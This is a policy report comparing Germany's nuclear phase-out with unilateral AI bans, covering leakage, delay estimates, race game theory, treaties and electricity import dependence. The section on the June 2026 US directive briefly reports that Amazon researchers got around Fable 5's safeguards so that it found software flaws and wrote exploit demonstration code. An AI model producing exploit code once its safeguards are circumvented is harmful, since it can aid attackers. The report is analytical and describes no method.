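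The nearest German parallel is fallout from plants across the border. Each reactor adds to that risk, so closing any of them helps. AI developers may not add risk in the same way. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a system that could cause a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and closing one developer lowers it to 34 percent. But if they all use the same methods, so that either all fail or none does, the risk is 10 percent with either five developers or four. Real developers copy a lot from each other, so closing one probably reduces the risk by less than the independent case suggests.

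The effect of a ban also depends on which developers it stops. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many companies can build powerful AI, the risk depends greatly on how carefully each trains, tests and guards its models. On that view, a ban that stopped only the careful developers could leave the world worse off. Amodei runs Anthropic and presumably counts it among the careful ones.

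A consumption ban can keep foreign AI out of the country's banks, hospitals and power grid, which would limit the damage if a system went wrong. It also withholds money from foreign developers that could pay for their next model. However, it cannot stop a terrorist from using a foreign model.

| Reason for a ban | Where the harm arises | Production ban with free imports | Consumption ban | Nearest German reason |
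|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, water and land use | At the data centre | Ends it at home, may move it abroad | Weak, because work for export can continue | Accidents and waste inside Germany |
| Theft of weights | At the developer, then anywhere | Leaves nothing to steal at home | Weak | Fissile material reaching criminals |
| Job loss | Where workers compete with AI | Almost no effect, and AI jobs go too | Partial, because goods made with AI still come in | None |
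| Manipulation and loss of skills | Among users | Little effect | Works for services sold openly | None |
| Catastrophic misuse | Anywhere | Helps only if fewer dangerous models appear, or later | Attackers can ignore it | Spread of nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control, including accidents that spread | Anywhere | Same | Keeps AI out of important domestic systems | Fallout from plants across the border |

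### Who has compared AI with nuclear technology

Nobody seems to have compared AI policy with Germany's nuclear exit in print, in English or German, so the comparison is this report's own.

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology often mean nuclear weapons. When Claudia Roth, then Germany's culture commissioner, said the problem was how people handle AI and not AI itself, Zimmermann replied in *Blackbox* that one could say the same of the atomic bomb. He was arguing that governments must be able to regulate AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors of the American bill liken its prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

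Others use nuclear power as a model of strict regulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI companies should have to justify the safety of dangerous projects in at least as much detail as nuclear operators do. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents far less likely than AI causing human extinction, which many experts give a 10 percent chance. Neither uses a country that closed its reactors as an example.

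*AI OUT OF CONTROL*, a blog post by the German IT company Deepshore, comes closest to this comparison. Deepshore calls AI somewhat similar to nuclear energy and asks how the EU's AI Act can protect people from services run in China, such as DeepSeek.

Someone who wants to ban data centres because of their power use can learn a lot from the German exit, but someone who fears losing control of AI has more to learn from arms control. A reactor mainly endangers its own region, so a country can sensibly close its reactors alone. Because nuclear weapons can threaten people on the other side of the world, governments have tried to control them with treaties and inspections.

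### The objection that a ban leaves the risks in place

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the superintelligence bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". It also argued that a ban would deprive Americans of medical advances and lower prices, and that many of the worst dangers are speculative.

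If Americans could still buy foreign AI under a ban, they would keep many of AI's benefits, as Germans kept their electricity, but some of their money would go to Chinese developers. Without imports, they would pay those developers nothing but lose more of the benefits.

ITIF is right that an American ban would not eliminate the risk of losing control of AI. But a policy can be worthwhile even if it only reduces a risk, and the German closures also reduced the risk of fallout without eliminating it. The better test is whether the ban would make a catastrophe less likely or delay it long enough for people to prepare.

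Senior American politicians share the concern about China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Reuters in reporting that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. ITIF's short statement doesn't answer these questions. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously and thinks people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit it. In the worst case he describes, an authoritarian state would use AI to gain permanent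 military and economic dominance.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri disputes that any lead would last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for a lead of a few months makes no sense. These figures predate the cyber test of July 2026, in which the American models were well ahead. This is a good argument against dropping regulation to win a race, but it supports a unilateral ban less, because if Chinese developers can catch up within months, the ban delays dangerous AI by only months.

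Sanders and Casar would answer that their plan also includes international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Until such agreements exist, the case for acting alone depends on whether the ban would gain useful time, set an example or make a treaty easier to reach.

### How much time a ban would buy

If the leading developers stop, they delay dangerous AI by roughly the time the next developer needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the delay would be about six months if the United States stopped alone, because the nearest Chinese company is about that far behind. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they expect another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

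The American figure depends on Chinese developers keeping their current pace. They might slow down, since they could no longer learn from new American models, or speed up if they gained American customers, chips and researchers.

Carlsmith shows how a developer with far fewer chips could catch up through better methods alone. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings to draw level with a leader that has stopped, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6:

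8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

8 months × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

The estimate has a wide margin of error, from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first figure could be from 17 to 46 months. Progress might slow if the ban left fewer chips for experiments. But Amodei reports that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its successors, so the shorter times seem more likely.

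Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Six months is much shorter than the delay he has in mind, and shorter still than the one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

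Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from dropping out of the race. A developer burns its lead when it pauses to work on safety and resumes development before anyone overtakes it. The bill's temporary pause could work like this if the new department had its rules ready within about six months. The permanent ban would mean dropping out, at least for the systems it covers. Other developers would build those systems, and Americans might no longer be allowed to keep the most capable models for safety research. Americans could still publish safety methods, but they could not make anyone use them.

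If safe superintelligence would save lives, even a worldwide delay means that some people die who could have been saved. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at around 0.1 percent. He therefore thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, concludes that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worth it. By Carlsmith's standard, a six-month delay would have to lower the risk by 0.05 to 0.5 points to be worthwhile. That seems achievable if the remaining developers work seriously on safety, but an American ban can't ensure that they do.

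### Whether other countries would follow

Carlsmith thinks competition over AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

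Suppose your government values a future led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, a shared future at 70, and extinction at zero. If both countries race, each has an even chance of coming first. The table gives the expected value for your country.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | half of 50 + half of 16 = 33 |

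If the rival goes slowly, you should too, since 63 is more than 50. If the rival races, you should race. A ban therefore makes sense if it makes the rival likely enough to slow down. Suppose the rival would certainly race if you did. Racing is then worth 33, and a ban is worth more than that once the rival has at least a 36 percent chance of following it:

16 + 47p = 33, so p ≈ 0.36.

The result depends on how much the two governments fear each other. If a government sees no value in a future led by its rival and values a shared future at 50, going slowly together is worth only 45 to it, and racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma again. The model also assumes that both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't believe in it may race regardless.

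The events of September 2026 were not encouraging. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Trump answered that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Trump and Xi have since met, and their governments have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no agreement to slow it down. The German government was also sceptical of the American companies' call, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026).

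More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies also asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), a Times of India article, reports that the White House science adviser told the companies much the same, but none stopped. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives make a slowdown unlikely.

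All this shows how governments respond to a request, so it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a ban. Chinese commentators could easily dismiss Amodei's request because the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times added, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), that the companies were still building up computing power and releasing new models. A law that closed American projects would be harder to dismiss as a trick for staying ahead.

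However, the bill also calls for export controls, which are probably the best way to limit leakage. Tarun Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. But the more the United States restricts China's chips, the more its ban looks like part of a plan to hold China back, and the less likely China is to adopt one too.

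Germany did not face this dilemma, because it never tried to stop France from buying reactor parts. Even so, most of its neighbours went back to supporting nuclear power.

### Whether a ban would make a treaty easier

The United States renounced biological weapons first and negotiated afterwards. President Nixon ended its programme in 1969, and countries began signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The American decision probably helped, since nobody could accuse the United States of trying to keep an arsenal that others had to give up. But the United States also gave up fairly little, because it still had nuclear weapons and its officials saw little military use for biological ones. Giving up the most advanced AI would be a far greater sacrifice. The treaty also lacked effective inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it, which Carlsmith cites as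 a warning for AI.

A country that stops first may also weaken its bargaining position. If American developers have already closed their most advanced projects, China gains little by promising to close its own. A law that took effect only when China passed a similar one would preserve China's incentive to agree, but it would not slow American development until then. The bill's sponsors could reply that Congress can repeal a ban, so China would still have a reason to negotiate if it wanted the American projects to stay closed.

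Amodei proposes to begin with inspection. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Amodei wants governments to require this of other leading developers. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order. Inspection burdens a country much less than a ban, and other governments will want it in any treaty.

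A domestic ban could also prepare a country for a treaty by creating an agency that knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The American bill's pause would begin at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the agreement's limit for banned runs, so a country that had enforced only the pause would still have a lot to do to comply with the agreement.

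Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily find out whether a government is secretly working on better methods. Carlsmith sees another difficulty if the treaty lets developers continue once they have shown that a new model is safe. Developers would have to show inspectors how the model works, and some inspectors might pass the details to a rival country. A treaty that stopped all advanced development would avoid this, though Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept one.

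### What difference a country's size makes

A small country's production ban works as well against local harms as a large country's, because closing a data centre relieves the local grid in either case. A large country can better protect users from manipulation and other harm, since foreign companies are more likely to change a product to keep access to a big market.

The risk of losing control of AI is different, because a ban in a country without a leading developer would barely delay the developers at the frontier. Carlsmith assumes that even a coalition of many countries would not be enough if it included neither the United States nor China.

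The length of the delay depends on how soon the next developer can build an equally capable model, so a large share of the world's computing power does not guarantee a long delay either. Anthropic says in a paper on American leadership in AI that democracies have a substantial lead over China in computing power. But even a country with most of the world's chips could find that stopping delays such a model by only six months.

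Some small countries can also influence AI development abroad through their exports. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan trains many frontier models, so a ban on AI development there would change little. If either stopped exporting these machines or chips, developers everywhere would run short of new chips, though they could keep using the ones they had.

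Germany has some of this influence too, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. If Germany stops selling reactor fuel, operators abroad can usually find another supplier, but ASML has no other source for these mirrors. A German ban on exporting them could eventually slow AI development in every country, while a ban on training AI in Germany would hardly affect the rest of the world.

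## Dependence on foreign suppliers of electricity and AI

Most purchases from abroad create a weaker dependence than the one between ASML and Zeiss. A baker whose mill closes can buy flour from another mill for a little more, but has to stop baking if no other mill is within reach. Similarly, a country depends more on a foreign supplier if losing the supply would force it to go without than if it could pay more for a domestic substitute.

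Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate question from leakage. A purchase that causes no extra production abroad can still leave the buyer in trouble if the seller fails or refuses to deliver.

### Why Germany buys electricity it could make

The Bundesnetzagentur says that Germany usually imports electricity when producing it at home would cost more. For most of the year, Germany does have idle power plants while it imports, which supports this explanation. Its coal and gas plants produced 156 TWh in 2025, an average of about 18 GW, from a combined capacity of very roughly 65 GW. Net imports averaged 2.5 GW, so German plants could have produced that electricity in most hours, at a higher price and with more pollution.

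Averages don't show the hours when electricity is scarce, though. At 8 a.m. on the windless morning of 12 December 2024, Germany needed 66.9 GW and imported about a quarter of it. If 85 percent of its coal and gas plants had been ready to run, they could have supplied about 55 GW. Biomass and river power might have added 8 GW, pumped storage 9 GW for a few hours, and wind and sun 1 GW. With that total of 73 GW, Germany could probably have met demand that hour without imports, but with little to spare. The same supply would not be enough on a very cold evening, when demand can exceed 75 GW.

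Electricity is rarely scarce in Germany. The exchange price, a rough sign of scarcity, went above €300 per MWh in 41 hours of 2024 and 40 hours of 2025. In those hours, cheaper power abroad doesn't fully explain Germany's imports. Its neighbours are also likely to be short of electricity then, because the same cold, still weather often covers much of Europe.

Replacing imported electricity with domestic gas power would still leave Germany dependent on foreign suppliers, because it imports nearly all its gas. A gas plant burns about 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so replacing the net imports of 2025 would have taken about 44 TWh of gas. Maksimenko reports that German gas stores were only 61 percent full at the start of the 2026 heating season, and that the storage operators' association, INES, warned of shortages from January if the winter was extremely cold. Lignite is the only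 main power plant fuel that Germany produces in large amounts.

### What the prices of 2026 show

Critics of Germany's electricity imports point to their cost. From January to September 2026, Germany paid €5.7 billion for imported electricity and earned €4.3 billion from exports, although it imported and exported almost equal amounts. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Stromhandel* calls the €1.4 billion difference a sign of a decisive weakness.

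Nearly all of the deficit in Germany's electricity trade comes from the difference in price. According to the Destatis figures that Maksimenko reports, imports cost an average of €116 per MWh and exports brought in €87. The gap of €29 per MWh comes to about €1.4 billion on 49.2 TWh. These averages come from customs-style trade statistics, so they can't be compared directly with exchange prices. Germany sells a lot of electricity when its solar panels and wind turbines produce more than it needs, which is when electricity is cheap. The exchange price was negative in 573 hours of 2025. Germany buys more on still evenings, when electricity is expensive.

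A country can profit both from exporting electricity at a low price and from importing it at a higher one. Suppose Germany sells 1 MWh of solar power at noon for €87. The panels would have produced it anyway at almost no cost, so nearly all of the €87 is gain. In the evening, Germany buys 1 MWh for €116 instead of starting a gas plant that costs €140 to run, which saves €24. Without these trades, Germany would be about €111 worse off, even though its trade balance would be €29 better.

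The critics have a point about cost, although a high import bill does not mean that Germany had no alternative to imports. The average import price rose by 38.9 percent in a year, while the average export price rose by only 20.6 percent. A country with more domestic plants that run cheaply in the evening, such as reactors, would have been less affected. The postponement of the closures in early 2023 lowered German prices by almost €9 per MWh, according to Glynos and Scharf, which suggests that part of the import bill is a cost of the closures.

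Data from the third quarter of 2026 support the regulator's view that price determines Germany's electricity trade. Wholesale prices rose by 51.7 percent in Germany, by 64.7 percent on average in the neighbouring countries and by 144.2 percent in France. German exports to France more than tripled, and Germany imported much less electricity. A country that could not do without imports would probably not have responded this way, though imports are easiest to cut in summer, when long days increase solar output.

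### When French reactors failed in 2022

Delayed maintenance, corroded pipes and a shortage of cooling water kept about half of France's reactors out of service in the summer of 2022. Available nuclear capacity sometimes fell below 30 GW, out of a total of about 61 GW. France, a net exporter of electricity for decades, became a net importer that year.

The effect on trade is hard to measure because EDF schedules reactor maintenance for the summer, when demand and prices are low. As a result, French electricity prices in ordinary years are higher when more reactors are available. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* corrects for this by comparing hours with similar demand, and finds that prices are lower and exports are larger when more reactors are available.

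The study then fits equations to data from 2018 to 2023, specifying how each quantity depends on others, such as demand on temperature and price on demand. It estimates that the reactor outages reduced France's average net exports by 5.6 GW. Over a full year that would be 49 TWh, more than twice Germany's net imports in 2025. High gas prices raised French electricity prices far more than the outages did, adding over €110 per MWh. The outages also raised prices in Spain.

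Some of the German coal plants that helped supply France in 2022 came out of reserve. The government let them return to the market that summer, and the first was running within weeks. This is the best evidence that German imports are mostly a choice, but Germany now has less spare capacity. If half of France's reactors went offline again, Germany would have three fewer reactors and fewer coal plants than in 2022, and it would compete with French buyers for Dutch and Danish electricity.

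The outages also show why counting power plants can overstate how secure a supply is. France's 56 reactors follow a few standard designs, so they are not independent sources, and a fault in one can also be present in others. When EDF found cracks in one plant, it had to inspect others of the same type.

### Swedish and Norwegian complaints

Swedish and Norwegian politicians complain that German demand makes electricity expensive in their countries. On 12 December 2024, the German exchange price rose above €900 per MWh for an hour, and prices also jumped in southern Sweden and southern Norway. The Swedish energy minister, Ebba Busch, said she was furious with the Germans and blamed their reactor closures. Her Norwegian counterpart, Terje Aasland, complained in cruder terms. Norway's governing Labour Party wanted to let two old power cables to Denmark lapse when they came up for renewal in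 2026.

The Swedish government had already refused a permit in June 2024 for the Hansa PowerBridge, a planned 700-megawatt cable to northern Germany, because it expected the cable to raise prices in southern Sweden. Busch later said Germany should first split its single price zone, in which the wholesale price is the same everywhere. Germany has much of its wind power in the north and much of its industry in the south, with too few power lines between them. With separate zones, electricity would often be cheaper in northern Germany, and Swedes near the cable would less often pay a price set by demand in Bavaria. The German government has kept the single zone.

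The Nordic politicians are right that power cables can spread high prices between countries. During the energy crisis the price in southernmost Norway almost quadrupled, even though Norway generates nearly all its electricity from water. New cables to Germany and Britain had opened in 2021, and a dry year pushed prices up further. However, the German reactor closures do not fully explain the price spikes. The immediate cause of the December 2024 spike was the weather, and Sweden had closed six reactors in its southern half since 1999.

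Neither country stopped selling electricity to Germany. Fraunhofer ISE's *Stromerzeugung 2026 Halbjahr* lists both among Germany's suppliers in the first half of 2026, when German net imports were only 1.3 TWh, down from 9.6 TWh a year earlier. EU members would find it difficult to stop, because the EU treaty protects exports to other member states as well as imports from them. Norway is outside the EU but has accepted many of the same market rules. A government can refuse to build a new cable or replace an old one, but either decision gives the buyer years to adjust.

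### Whether Germany could restart its reactors

A buyer is also less dependent if it can resume making the product. Chancellor Merz, who regrets the nuclear exit, has called it "irreversible", according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*. Before the 2025 election, his party talked of reopening some closed plants. It dropped the idea in coalition talks because the Social Democrats refused.

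The legal obstacle to reversing the phase-out is the Atomic Energy Act, which Parliament could amend with an ordinary majority. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 208 of the 630 seats in 2025, and the far-right AfD, which supports nuclear power, won 152. Together they could pass the change, but DW reports that Merz has ruled out working with the AfD. His description of the phase-out as "irreversible" therefore partly reflects his refusal to rely on AfD votes.

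The condition of Germany's closed nuclear plants varies and gets worse every month. Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, told Brussels Signal that some plants could be repaired, and that this would mostly be cheaper and faster than building new ones because the buildings and part of the equipment are still there. Rainer Klute, a nuclear advocate, conceded on television that dismantling had done a lot of damage but thought it could be reversed. Neither gave a cost or a date for a particular plant. An American case gives their view some support. In 2025 the US regulator allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan, closed three years earlier, to return to operating status, although its owner had not cut up the plant.

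Dismantling is well under way in Germany. All three of the last plants had dismantling permits by 2024, and in October 2025 RWE blew up the two 160-metre cooling towers at Gundremmingen. To restart a reactor, an owner would also need fuel made to order, trained operators and a full safety review, which the last reactors were allowed to skip because they were about to close. The three owners have said they don't want to return to nuclear power. A government could offer them money, but it would have to persuade them that the next government would not close the plants again, and German nuclear law changed direction twice within a year in 2010 and 2011.

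Some Christian Democrats prefer small modular reactors, which factories would build in parts. According to DW, RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said no private company could invest in them at present because no supplier would commit to a fixed price and construction time. So Merz's view probably holds for the next few years, and almost permanently for the old plants. This matters less for dependence on imports than it sounds, since Germany can build gas plants, batteries and wind turbines without changing the nuclear ban.

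### The American directive of June 2026

Users of foreign AI had a much more abrupt experience in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

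Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality while they were online, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order amounted to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

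A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the directive. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the directive withheld very little from attackers, because they could have used another model.

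The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software on a remote server is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, but a user of Fable sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because customers can also reverse-engineer the source code of ordinary software, and the rules do not treat selling the software as releasing that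 code.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the courts had little time to act because the government was already backing down. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, noting "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day, after a 19-day interruption. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

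Losing the newest model for nineteen days was a small loss for most offices, which could go back to the previous one. It was worse for companies that had built Fable into their daily work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe such companies having to stop in the middle of tasks, with no claim under their contracts. Axios also reports that allied governments lost help with their cyber defences. The political effect was larger than the practical one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for Europe to have its own AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders.

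### How the two supplies compare

A country that banned a class of AI at home and bought it abroad would be in a weaker position than Germany is with electricity.

| | German electricity imports | AI services from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before supply stops | Months for planned outages, years for a refused cable, none for a sudden fault | None in June 2026 |
| Suppliers | Ten countries with many power plants | A few companies, nearly all in two countries |
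| Common rules | EU treaties and a joint auction | None that guarantee access |
| Substitute at home | Idle coal and gas plants, within hours to weeks | Older or downloaded models, within days; a new frontier model, in years if at all |

The number of suppliers matters most when they can fail separately. Germany's three largest suppliers of imported electricity, Denmark, the Netherlands and France, provided 57 percent of its imports in the first nine months of 2026, and a fault in a French reactor doesn't affect a Danish wind farm. Switching from one American AI company to another gives a German customer less protection, because the American government can restrict both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

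Chinese models offer a second source of AI, and many can be downloaded. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, argues that the directive drove customers toward such models because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of copies already on a customer's own servers. AI is easier to secure than electricity in this way, because a terabyte of model weights can be stored indefinitely, while storing electricity for a winter is expensive. But a stored model becomes outdated as attackers get newer ones, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation.

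The common rules of the electricity trade are the hardest part to replace. EU law requires Sweden to sell electricity to Germany even when a Swedish minister is furious with the Germans, and German buyers can go to court if a neighbour breaks that law. No such arrangement exists between the countries that make AI and those that only use it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme for giving trusted partners access to advanced AI. Such a promise would help, but buyers may doubt that it would be kept. In January 2025 the Biden administration drew up a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American chips and model weights, and the next administration cancelled it four months later.

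Countries that doubt a foreign supplier may build their own alternative, as Europe did in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, although allied with Washington, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI will follow the same course, with even allies wastefully duplicating each other's work. They doubt that most states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and advise them to control what they can, mainly by running models on their own servers and sharing capacity with neighbours.

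Germany banned one way of generating electricity and kept several others, so it has a substitute when imports fail. A state that bans both training and running a class of AI has no domestic way to provide it. If the foreign supplier stops, people have only the weaker models that the law still allows. A ban on training alone is less risky in this respect, because domestic data centres could keep running a model trained elsewhere. A ban on both could include an emergency exception, with an approved model's weights kept in storage and one site licensed to run them if imports stopped, though some supporters of the ban would see that as a way around it.

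The cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so a state that ended an AI ban after three years would need 8 to 43 times as much money to train one as when the ban began. Matching the models it had before the ban would become much cheaper, because methods improve. The state could probably regain its earlier capabilities if it still had people with the expertise, but it would be unlikely to catch up with the leading developers.

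People who support a ban because they think AI is dangerous may not mind losing imported AI, since they want less of it. The government might mind a great deal if the imports stopped during a wave of cyberattacks. Germany faced similar pressure in 2022, when gas was short, and briefly postponed closing three reactors. It could do this because the reactors were still intact and staffed. A government that had closed its AI laboratories several years earlier could repeal its ban quickly, but it would have no domestic AI systems ready to use.
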